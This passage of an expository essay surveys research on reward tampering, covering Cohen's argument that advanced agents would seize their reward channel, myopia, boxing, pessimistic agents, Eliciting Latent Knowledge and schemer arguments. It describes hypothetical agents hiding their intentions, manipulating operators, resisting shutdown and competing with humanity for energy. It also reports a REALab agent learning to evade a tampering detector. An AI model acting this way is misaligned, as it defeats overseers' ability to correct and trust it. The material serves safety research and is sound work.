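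They also differ over what a trained AI will end up pursuing. Yudkowsky argues that training a system on even an exact objective does not give it that objective. He accepts that an AI's goal might come to point at things in the world by accident, as some human goals do, but says that nobody knows how to arrange this using rewards and sensory inputs. His claim about webcams is therefore a conditional one about what would happen if an AI did maximise a function of its inputs. Cohen goes further and predicts that a sufficiently advanced reward learner will do so. (The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued, against predictions like Cohen's, that reward need not become a trained agent's goal.)

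Yudkowsky's "every world" is a very high standard. Even the greenhouse without pictures fails it, because a world with pictures is possible. His claim is alarming only if an AI can reach many of the worlds in which the images mislead, and Cohen and his co-authors explicitly assume that it can.

### The six assumptions

Their full argument runs from the two hypotheses to a catastrophe for humanity, and it needs six assumptions:

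1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. The agent probably does not have a large inductive bias in favour of μ-dist and against μ-prox.
4. Experiments that can tell μ-dist from μ-prox cost little, according to both hypotheses.
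5. If we cannot conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that has tested its reward channel and has learned that controlling the channel increases its reward. The other two make that agent dangerous. In the greenhouse, the starting odds of 20 to 1 replace the third assumption, since odds of a trillion to one would have kept the AI gardening for any realistic length of time.

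### Can AI systems form hypotheses and test them?

Cohen defends the first assumption by describing an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do very well, it must use its early attempts at each game to learn what earns reward, and the rest to exploit what it has learned. He thinks many economically valuable tasks are similar.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a task much like this one. Its 70 text games hid the rules and the winning conditions, so players could discover them only by experimenting. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model that played all the games, won 50. For each game, at least one person won on the first attempt, but different people played different games, so this doesn't show how well an average person would do. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games when it had to discover the rules and 69 when it was told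 them, so almost all of its difficulty was in discovering them. The models still fell short of the best human players when the runs ended in August 2026, but this doesn't refute the assumption, which is about more advanced agents.

The same games provide some evidence for the second assumption. Many had a "creative mode", in which players could experiment without using up their limited steps. Gemini used this mode when it did not know the rules and almost stopped using it when it did. A rational planner would do the same, because experimenting is useful only when there is something to learn. The games do not test whether a model would use these skills on its own reward channel. The hidden rules were things like "lilies grow only on the graves of roses", and none concerned the source of the model's rewards.

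Cohen has designed agents for which the second assumption fails, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents for which it holds.

### The cost of finding out

The greenhouse AI needed 180 steps because it gave up a 0.9 chance of reward to run its test. A cleverer AI would wait until a plant had died. It would then lose nothing by holding up the picture, since μ-dist predicts a reward of 0 either way, while μ-prox predicts a reward of 1 with the picture. The test would therefore be worth running even with a single step left.

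This illustrates why Cohen thinks the fourth assumption will usually hold. Anyone who says that the agent would lose too much by testing has to show that this is true of every possible test, and the agent may be much better than they are at finding an exception. The assumption fails in some narrow settings. A chess program chooses among perhaps 20 moves at a time, and it is hard to see how it could use pawn moves to find out whether a computer was scoring its games. Even the dead-plant test is risky if people might switch off an AI that they saw waving a photograph at the webcam.

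An agent that stops receiving rewards after training cannot test the hypotheses, because they no longer predict different observations. The greenhouse AI would permanently keep its odds of 20 to 1. It would grow strawberries, and might keep the picture in case a plant died. However, it could not learn new tasks from new rewards, and few developers would give up that ability without a strong reason.

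Designers can also make testing less worthwhile by making the agent myopic, so that it values only rewards in the near future. Many RL agents give each step's reward a fraction γ of the weight given to the previous step's. Over an endless series of steps, the test that gives up 0.9 in reward is then worthwhile only if 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 180, which requires γ above about 0.994. *MONA* (2025) trains the agent only on the reward for its next action, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. This reward does not depend on what later happens in the world, but it expresses an overseer's approval of where the action seems to be leading, so the agent can still do useful long-term work.

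A myopic AI would still test the picture on a dead plant, because the test would lose it no reward. Once it knew that the picture worked, it would hold it up to get the next reward. Myopia mainly rules out plans that sacrifice reward now to control the channel later, which are the plans Cohen fears most. He doubts that an agent concerned only with the next hour would try to take over the world. But he warns that such an agent might gain by tampering with the clock that ends the hour, so designers should ask how long it would need to break the clock rather than how long it would need to seize power.

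### From a photograph to a fight over energy

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains how fooling a camera could lead to endangering humanity. In its example, an agent gets rewards when its camera detects a smiling person, so it glues a printed photograph of a smile over the lens. If the agent plans far ahead, it must then guard against anyone who might remove the photograph, and after that against more remote threats, such as a comet. More energy always makes the camera a little safer. In the interview, Cohen imagines an agent that is almost certain of maximum reward for the next million years, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing it. The agent would still act to reduce that chance to one in ten million. People need energy too, for instance to grow food, and according to the sixth assumption, they would lose the competition for it.

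One of the interviewers asked Cohen why the agent wouldn't simply change a line of its own code, which is surely easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that this alone would not secure its rewards, because people would notice and shut it down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that the prospect of tampering later gives an AI reasons to preserve itself now and to hide its intentions until it has enough power to tamper safely.

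By the same reasoning, an agent that expected to lose the contest would leave the channel alone. So if a weak agent can foresee being shut down, its good behaviour is poor evidence of what a stronger one would do. It also means nobody can safely test the last part of Cohen's argument.

The sixth assumption is nearly true by definition, since an agent that cannot outplay people is not "sufficiently advanced". It does not imply that anyone will build such an agent, and Cohen finds it plausible that this could take another 80 years. He also rejects using other advanced AIs as guards. If they are also reward learners, the strongest agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse.

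Engineers can do more about the fifth assumption. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) proposes putting the computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who asks questions and gives rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave, and the agent maximizes only the rewards within the episode. It can therefore affect the outside world only after those rewards have ended. In the interview, Cohen adds that the agent should act only by displaying text on a screen, and that sensors should end the episode early if anything threatens the seal.

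Yudkowsky thinks that boxing can work only for relatively weak AIs, because human operators "are not secure systems". The sealed room does not require a secure operator, because it removes the agent's reason to manipulate the operator into doing anything after the door opens. It does not stop wireheading, since the agent might well manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards. Cohen concedes this and calls it bad but not a disaster. The drawback of the room is that the rest of the world gets only what one person can understand and carry out of it.

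### Pessimistic agents

The agents Cohen designed to escape the second assumption avoid the test because they assume it will turn out badly. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. For each plan, the agent calculates the reward it would get under whichever of these models is least favourable, then picks the plan with the highest result.

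Gardening in the greenhouse earns 0.9*N* under both hypotheses. Trying the picture once earns only 0.9(*N* − 1) under μ-dist, the worse case. If the AI keeps both models, it will therefore garden however many steps remain, and the threshold of 180 no longer applies.

The choice of β matters when the AI favours μ-prox instead. At odds of 20 to 1, μ-prox has about 95.2 per cent of the AI's belief. With β at 0.95, the AI would keep only μ-prox and hold up the picture, but with β at 0.99 it would keep both models and garden. Refusing the test on a dead plant takes more pessimism, because the AI loses nothing by that test even under μ-dist. To refuse, it must also keep some model in which holding up the picture ends badly, for example because people respond by cutting off its rewards.

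An agent this cautious would explore too little to become useful, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent sometimes lets the mentor choose its action, and learns from the results. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove that designers can choose the set of world models and β so that the agent will very probably never be the first to cause any event in a given class, for any class of events up to a given complexity. The designers do not have to describe the event in advance. Nobody could run the agent as defined, because the calculations are intractable.

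*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar caution from a simpler design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that rewards as low as −*L* are possible, for some large *L*. Long experience of good rewards makes it confident about familiar activities, but it cannot rule out a terrible reward when it does something new. If growing a strawberry earns 0.9 and the picture earns either 1 or −*L*, the agent will prefer the picture only if it puts the chance of −*L* below 0.1/(1 + *L*). That threshold is about one in a thousand when *L* is 100, compared with one in ten when *L* is 0.

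Ebtekar and Cohen's agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. They prove that the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the total number of steps, so the share of such steps approaches zero. They also prove that if a short enough program can recognise an event in the agent's history, that event will not happen for the first time while the agent is acting on its own plan. How well this protects against a particular trick depends on how simple the trick is to recognise. The agent is only an ideal, like AIXI, on which it is based.

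Pessimism can also strengthen methods that keep an AI close to human behaviour. A quantilizer, for example, needs a trusted range of plans, usually taken from a learned imitation of a person. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible imitator gives a small probability to many actions because it cannot rule them out. If it gives a scheme a one-in-a-million chance and the quantilizer picks from the best trillionth of plans, nothing stops the quantilizer from choosing that scheme, even if no person would ever try it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a pessimistic imitator that withholds probability from actions it is unsure about and asks for help instead. The AI then avoids anything the person might never do, rather than only what it knows the person would never do.

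All these designs rely on the mentor's or demonstrator's conduct for protection. If a mentor in the greenhouse ever holds a photograph of a strawberry in front of the webcam, even just to check that the classifier is working, fooling the webcam is no longer unprecedented, so the guarantees against unprecedented events don't cover it.

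## Which of the two goals a learner's inductive biases favour

If experience doesn't change the odds between the distal and the proximal goal, the starting odds determine what the learner does. These odds come from its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The odds of 20 to 1 in the greenhouse example were only an illustration. Cohen's third assumption is that an advanced agent probably has no large bias towards μ-dist, the hypothesis that strawberries bring reward, over μ-prox, the hypothesis that the classifier's reports bring reward.

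### A chessboard and a greenhouse

Cohen accepts that this assumption fails for some agents, such as one that has only ever seen chessboards and played chess. The simplest account of its experience is that the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward. To state μ-prox, it would have to describe a planet, a computer there simulating chess games, and a memory cell recording who won. None of this would help the agent predict the next position, so it could start out overwhelmingly confident in μ-dist.

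The greenhouse AI has to model the physical world anyway. Once its world model covers the webcam and the computer, the description of μ-prox is only slightly longer than that of μ-dist. Cohen expects most advanced agents to be in this position, because most valuable work involves the real world and because developers will probably build many agents on top of pretrained world models.

Some agents do valuable work on narrow problems without modelling the wider world. AlphaTensor, for example, searches for ways to multiply matrices and doesn't need to represent the computer it runs on. But a person first had to notice that this problem was worth solving. Cohen argues that an AI strong enough to be dangerous would be better than people at finding such problems, so developers with real-world aims would have little reason to confine it to one. He overlooks that a developer who believed this argument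 would have a good reason to confine the AI anyway, to avoid the danger.

Cohen also argues that an agent that dismissed μ-prox without evidence would probably be dogmatic in general, and so less capable. A bias limited to hypotheses about the reward channel would avoid that problem, but someone would have to know how to build it in.

He has estimated how often the assumption might fail among very advanced agents whose developers are not trying to avoid the problem. He gives a 25 per cent chance that it fails for at least 35 per cent of them, a 10 per cent chance that it fails for at least 75 per cent, and a 3 per cent chance that it fails for at least 90 per cent. These figures are his own judgements, and he calls them optimistic because he deliberately shaded them towards human survival.

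### From bits to odds

Theorists often measure simplicity by description length, the number of bits in the shortest description of a hypothesis. An agent like AIXI halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit. If μ-prox takes *k* more bits to describe than μ-dist, the starting odds are 2^*k* to 1 in favour of μ-dist.

These odds determine how long the greenhouse AI must expect to run for testing the picture to be worthwhile. The earlier calculation gave 180 steps at odds of 20 to 1, and it gives 9*K* steps at odds of *K* to 1.

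| Extra bits for μ-prox | Odds in favour of μ-dist | Steps needed before the test pays | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 9 | 9 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | about 9,200 | two and a half hours |
| 20 | about a million to 1 | about 9.4 million | three and a half months |
| 30 | about a billion to 1 | about 9.7 billion | three centuries |

Ten bits is roughly the information in two letters of the alphabet, so a small difference in how an agent describes the world can greatly change how long it behaves well. The protection can also disappear quickly. If a fluke is again 1 per cent likely, two successes with the picture would turn odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of μ-dist into about 10 to 1 against it. And no bias, however large, will prevent the test on a dead plant, because the agent loses nothing by running it. A bias towards μ-dist is therefore most useful in an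 agent that cannot run tests, such as one that stops receiving rewards after training.

The number of bits also depends on the description language. A language with a short word for "whatever the webcam reports" would favour μ-prox. Theorists often dismiss this problem because a translation program of fixed length lets any programming language imitate any other, so switching languages changes description lengths by at most a constant. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, doubts that such constants can always be ignored. They clearly matter here, because a translation program is much longer than ten bits.

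### The cost of a goal in a pretrained network

Developers usually train a neural network on a great deal of human writing before they give it a task, so it already has concepts such as "strawberry", "camera" and "score". Further training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. Which goal the network learns depends on how much harder it is to make one of these concepts into a goal than another.

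Joe Carlsmith studied how much complexity a goal adds to a model while asking whether training would produce "schemers", AIs that behave well during training in order to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that a schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one. Carlsmith estimates that if a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters or fewer. But the model needs these concepts to understand the world whatever its goal is, so the goal may only need to point to one of them.

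To illustrate this, Carlsmith imagines that the model keeps its concepts in a numbered database. In one of his examples, the intended goal is at location 12,634 and reward is at location 35,364. These numbers take 14 and 16 bits to write in binary, and the two-bit difference would give odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the intended goal. The locations are invented, and Carlsmith warns against relying on the illustration. He sees no clear reason why a concept that is harder to represent should also be harder to point to.

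In this picture, a model with 2^50 concepts (about a quadrillion) could give each one its own 50-bit label, so pointing to an average concept need not take more than 50 bits. Carlsmith concludes that a simpler goal saves very little. At one parameter per bit, 50 bits is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

For an agent that halves its prior for each extra bit of complexity, however, a 50-bit difference means odds of about a quadrillion to 1. The importance of that difference therefore depends heavily on whether SGD behaves like such an agent. Carlsmith is most convinced by the argument that SGD favours simplicity because a simple algorithm frees parameters for other work, which raises reward. Freeing fifty parameters out of a trillion would hardly raise it. He also mentions evidence that randomly chosen parameters tend to produce simple functions, which would bring SGD closer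 to the ideal agent, but he has not examined it in depth. Nobody has measured how many bits of goal complexity it takes to change what SGD produces.

Extra reasoning also takes computation. Carlsmith estimates that a schemer might spend ten of a network's 10,000 serial steps, or 0.1 per cent of its computation, on working out that it should behave well. He thinks this outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. Similarly, an AI that pursues reports has to work out that strawberries lead to reports, while an AI that pursues strawberries does not. This gives the distal goal a slight advantage during training, but it is smaller than the schemer's disadvantage, and Carlsmith thinks even the schemer's disadvantage could be too small to matter given the variation from choices such as when to stop training. His comparison also leaves out the order in which a network acquires its concepts and goals,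 which the AI researcher Steven Byrnes considers important.

### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made the most detailed attempt to get training to favour the distal solution. Its report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of complicated machinery. A predictor uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted video, and the AI carries out the plan that looks best. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake can look as good as one that stops a thief.

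If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a fake, its internal state should reflect the swap. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, hoping it will also answer honestly when people cannot tell.

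Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. They give the same answer in every training case but different answers when a plan fools people, so an AI that relied on the human simulator would have a reason to choose such plans.

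This is the strawberry problem with a human mind as the last part of the channel. As in the greenhouse, labelling mistakes favour the proximal solution, because a reporter that imitates people will reproduce their wrong labels. More knowledgeable labellers do not rule out that solution. Christiano and colleagues consider having AI assistants teach the labellers everything they can, but a reporter that simulates these better-informed people would still fit all the labels.

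They therefore look for a penalty that would make training produce the translator even when both reporters give the same answers. They treat this as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for a case that defeats it. The breaker's case only has to be possible, not likely.

### Penalties on complexity and computation

A penalty on complexity seems at first to favour the translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world and the way people draw conclusions from it, while the translator only has to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's concepts.

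The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The simulator's size depends only on the human model, so it stays the same, but the translator may have to grow. Defining "diamond" is easy if the predictor represents the world as solid objects. If it represents the world as atoms or fields, the definition has to span several layers of physics. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits and the translator 200,000. The penalty then favours the translator, but it would favour the simulator if a predictor with less human-like concepts pushed the translator above a million. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example isn't realistic, and they expect real mismatches between human and AI concepts to be messier.

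A penalty on computation is meant to favour the translator, because the predictor has already done most of the translator's work. The translator can look up a conclusion about the diamond, while the simulator has to reason its way through the human model. But looking things up can also take a lot of computation. In a predictor with 10^13 parts, even a simple question might require checking a great many of them, and the human reasoning needed for the training questions might be easy. Very hard questions would help only if the translator could answer them with less computation than the simulator, and neither reporter might be able to answer a question that depends on breaking a code. Christiano and colleagues consider this their most hopeful counterexample, because they cannot rule out a set of training questions that would give the translator a lasting speed advantage.

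"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising the reporter for all the computation the predictor used to produce whatever the reporter reads. The honest translator can stop reading once the predictor has computed where the diamond is, but the simulator of human beliefs has to wait for the finished video. The counterexample is a careful thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft will happen. A reporter that answers as soon as either result is available will be faster than an honest one, but wrong when the thief succeeds.

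Training could also penalise a simulator for working with many predictors. A translator would avoid this penalty because it fits only one. It might depend, for example, on whether two particular parts of that predictor have the same value, and would produce nonsense if attached to a different one. A simulator works with many predictors because it needs only the actions and the videos, but it could also avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the intended predictor and answering with nonsense if it is not. This check is easy to add if the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation of physics could be even with an enormous number of parts.

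People could also compare a reporter's answers across many cases. If two break-ins are nearly identical but only one leaves a visible trace, a simulator will report only that one, which looks suspicious. This check would fail against a reporter that gives whatever answers pass every consistency check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues argue that such a reporter would need little computation, but they call their argument "very far from watertight".

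The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's internal state changes. A human simulator can earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possible worlds that fit the video. It then describes the world it chose, so its answers vary without becoming more honest.

Christiano and colleagues found that none of the penalties they tried guarantees that training produces the translator, and that the risk of not getting it is greatest when the AI's concepts are furthest from human ones. These counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that simple training would produce the translator, and Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that some method works even in the worst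 case.

### What later work adds

Nearly five years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a general version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). In one of their examples, an agent learns to say whether code is correct from training examples that a human engineer has labelled without error. The agent could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

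Friedl and colleagues prove that perfect training labels alone cannot guarantee an honest agent. If the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside the training data, and the training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training, the method may produce an "evaluation simulator" instead. Indifference here means having no relevant inductive bias, so the theorem does not predict what real networks will do. To guarantee honesty, something else about the training method has to favour the honest agent.

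The theorem also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it leaves out the mismatch between their concepts that ARC used to argue against the complexity penalty. An honest agent may therefore be simple to specify in the setting where Friedl and colleagues prove their result, and a bias towards simplicity might be enough to favour one.

They also prove the stronger result that, if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator, so no bias among optimal agents can help. Real networks are not optimal, however, and may fail to learn some of their teachers' mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the errors. It did so more often when it had first been through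 unsupervised training related to the task, which probably made the right concept more prominent. These results support the hope that a network will learn the intended concept if that concept is simpler than the teacher's pattern of errors.

The strong models copied other errors, and Harris and colleagues expect systematic ones to persist. For example, if the people who grade answers like being agreed with, "agree with the user" is a simple rule that earns a lot of reward. They try to remove such errors by including a description of the grader in each training prompt. After training, they describe a better grader than any described during training.

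In one small experiment, a language model saw a simple addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. The simulated grader gave up to 1.5 points for wrongly agreeing with the user and 1 point for correctly disagreeing. In one version, each prompt stated how easily the grader could be swayed, and the final test described a grader who could not be swayed. The model then accepted an average of 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent without these descriptions. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to follow the description, while in the other three it stayed about as agreeable as before. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so chance decided which solution training found, even in this simple task.

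In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically slanted writing, with each example labelled by its slant. When asked for unbiased writing, the model was even-handed in 64.8 per cent of cases, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without labels and 82 per cent for the original model before any slanted training. The labels helped the model recover some of the even-handedness that its training examples lacked.

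### Whether it matters that more proximal goals exist

In the greenhouse, reward might depend on the strawberry, the pattern of light at the lens, the pixels, the classifier's output, the voltage on a wire or the number in a memory cell. Only the strawberry is the distal goal, but the existence of five alternatives doesn't necessarily make a learner likely to end up with one of them.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise this kind of reasoning as Carlsmith and others apply it to schemers. They show that it would also prove that neural networks can never learn addition. One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers on the other hundred million or so problems, yet the network generalised to unseen problems. Some networks do fit their training data and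 fail on other inputs. Researchers have found such networks close to the ones that training produces, but SGD seldom reaches them.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability if we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. With six hypotheses, the strawberry has a probability of 1/6, but if we divide them into just "strawberry" and "signal", it has a probability of 1/2. We could also raise its probability by listing ripe strawberries, small strawberries and strawberries still on the plant as separate goals.

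Their objection defeats the simple count, but the addition example doesn't show that networks favour distal goals, because its test problems were of the same kind as its training problems. In the greenhouse, an AI that pursues reports also generalises perfectly to new plants, pots and seasons, so its success with them would be no evidence of whether it would use a picture.

Some defenders of counting arguments reply that we should count settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. This makes more sense, because SGD searches through parameter settings, and simple functions may correspond to far more of them. But nobody has done this count for a goal about strawberries and a goal about reports. Belrose has answered that such arguments are much weaker.

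The number of proximal hypotheses is evidence only in combination with their lengths. Suppose there are 1,000 proximal hypotheses, each ten bits longer than μ-dist, and the picture would work under all of them. If we weight hypotheses by length, each is 1/1,024 as probable as μ-dist, but together they are about 98 per cent as probable, so the odds in favour of μ-dist fall from 1,024 to 1 to roughly even. Carlsmith relies most on a looser version of the argument, that if training could produce schemers in many ways, we should take the possibility seriously. He describes even this as a move towards agnosticism, and the same seems right for proximal goals.

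Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a precise goal at all. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Where most black dots are flies, evolution cannot select for one over the other. Belrose and Pope think there may be no fact of the matter, and that this is not a problem as long as the frog behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. But what makes the frog snap would matter if someone flicked black pellets past it, and an AI that can print photographs can create such situations for itself.

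### The hope that natural concepts are easy to learn

On the more optimistic view, "strawberry" is an unusually easy concept to learn because the world really does contain strawberries, and any good model of the world will pick them out. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed this idea, known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to a paraphrase in *Half-baked idea*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he holds that all reasoning systems converge on the same abstractions, and that the one for, say, a real diamond is easy to find. If so, the direct translator would stay short however large the predictor became, and ARC's counterexample to the complexity penalty would fail.

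In 2021, Christiano and colleagues could recognise some of what went on inside large language models, but much of it looked alien, and they thought it might become less understandable as models improved. A capable AI might also predict events using concepts that leave out the things people care about. For example, it might forecast the course of a society without representing any individual's beliefs.

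The forum post's proposal is meant to work without full convergence. It assumes that people mostly care about things they can easily interact with, which have typical sizes and speeds and move continuously. An AI that watches animals through a camera would search for the world model that contains the most objects with these properties. The world contains many more animals than the screen shows, so the search should settle on real animals.

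The author notes that the search needs a limit on complexity, because otherwise a model could invent more objects. One reader objected that the AI might assign the chosen properties to cells, atoms or quantum fields, and that it would have to communicate with people to learn to assign them as people do. The proposal also leaves the designers to choose the right properties, which may be much of the difficulty.

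Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not settle which goal a learner will favour. Photographs, cameras and scores are also natural concepts, and a network trained on human writing will have learned about all of them. Pretraining makes both the distal and the proximal goal easier to point to, and the odds between them depend only on how much easier one is to point to than the other. Carlsmith similarly argues that if concepts that come up often in training are easier to turn into goals, this makes the learner more likely to adopt reward as a goal, as well as the intended goal.

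Experiments on language models show that a prominent concept can displace the intended one. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways to find out whether a model considers a statement true without using correct labels for the task. Some methods used prompts, and others used probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The researchers added irrelevant features, such as flattery or a change of tense, to school mathematics problems. The more prominent the feature, the worse the methods did at picking out correct solutions.

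The same thing happened with features the researchers had not added. On a set of political statements, most methods did well when the prompt asked about political leaning and badly when it asked about truth, because they found political leaning either way. In another test, one method classified every politically liberal answer as correct. Combining several probes helped with some of these features but did not fully solve the problem, according to the full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

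These experiments are about extracting answers from a model, not about the goals that training gives it. They are still evidence against assuming that a method will find the intended concept just because the model has it. Truth is as natural a concept as any, and the prompts named it as the target, but the methods often found something else that was easier to pick out.

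## What training data would rule substitutes out

Training data can move a learner from the proximal goal to the distal one only through examples for which the two goals imply different labels. In the greenhouse, a real strawberry labelled "strawberry" fits both goals, and so does an empty bench labelled "no strawberry". Separating the goals requires examples in which the channel misreports the world but the label is correct. For example, the designers could hold a printed picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam, so that the classifier reports a strawberry, while a gardener standing beside the bench labels the scene "no strawberry".

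Suppose the gardener mislabels one example in 100 at random. When the classifier reports a strawberry that isn't there, the label "no strawberry" has a probability of 0.99 if the labels follow real strawberries and 0.01 if they follow the classifier's reports. Each example with that label multiplies the odds in favour of the distal goal by 0.99/0.01 = 99. An AI that starts at a million to one in favour of the proximal goal reaches roughly even odds after three such examples, and after four it favours the distal goal by 96 to 1.

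Someone who labels scenes from another room by watching the webcam's feed will label the picture "strawberry". Each such label shifts the odds by a factor of 99 toward the substitute, which cancels one of the gardener's labels.

### What the AI might learn instead

Four pictures rule out the goal "whatever makes the classifier report a strawberry" but not the goal "whatever makes the classifier report a strawberry, except pictures". An AI with the second goal would leave pictures alone and put a plastic strawberry on the bench. More pictures would not help, because every picture gets the same label under this goal as under the distal goal.

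The designers can add plastic strawberries, wax ones and video screens to the training data as negative examples. They can't list every fake, but variety still helps if the learner is biased toward short descriptions. If each exception takes ten bits to state, five exceptions make a rule 50 bits longer, while "a strawberry" stays the same length. The designers can also include real strawberries that the classifier misses. For example, they could cap the lens after the AI has watched a strawberry ripen, and label the scene "strawberry". Any rule that starts from the classifier's reports gets this example wrong, however many exceptions it has.

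But "whatever the gardener would call a strawberry" is also a short rule, and it fits all of these examples. This rule is the human simulator from the diamond-in-the-vault problem. Fakes that fool the gardener would rule it out, but the gardener cannot label them correctly.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that shows how narrow a lesson a network can learn from labelled examples. The experiment used REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples and its feedback passes through physical objects. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback value, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. The researchers trained a neural network to detect tampering, using labelled episodes with and without it. They then used the network to penalise an RL agent, and ended an episode whenever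 the network's estimated probability of tampering exceeded one half.

When tested on a separately trained agent that tampered, the detector missed no episode with tampering. But the agent that trained against it eventually found a way to evade it. Instead of moving one block to the desired place, it spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent it did so without triggering the detector. The detector had learned from labelled examples what tampering usually looked like, and the agent had a strong incentive to find an unusual kind.

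### When the labels can be wrong

Uesato's team could label episodes because in the simulator they could see both the true feedback and what the agent observed. Outside a simulator, any label might be corrupt. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied how much an agent can learn in that case. In their model, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes.

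"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first shows that no agent can do well if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. The paper measures an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows which world it is in. Every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In one greenhouse, strawberries are valuable and the reward for the picture is false. In the other, the designers want pictures and the reward for strawberries is false. The corruption functions differ so that the observed rewards are identical, and the agent therefore cannot learn from experience which greenhouse it is in. A state worth *r* in one is worth 1 − *r* in the other, so the better the agent does in one, the worse it would do in the other.

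This is not surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. Everitt's team also prove a more troubling result for much easier worlds, where the agent knows that only a few states can be corrupt, can travel anywhere and stay there, and has plenty of good states to choose from. Even there, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose almost all the true reward available, and so can one that treats observed reward only as evidence of the true reward. With 100 risky states, either can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 per step in the long run.

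Everitt and colleagues say this happens because an RL agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If a state falsely inflates the reward observed there, nothing the agent observes elsewhere can contradict it. Their remedy, decoupled feedback, lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. It could watch what a person does, read stories about good and bad outcomes, or return to the laboratory for a careful human evaluation of what it did elsewhere.

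In a small example, there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and every reward is 0 or 1. An ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either observation could be false, so the agent can rule out only the case in which both are. A decoupled agent can ask about the rewards of both states from each state. If it gets the answers 0 and 1 in both states, those are the true rewards, because both states would have to be corrupt for them to be wrong.

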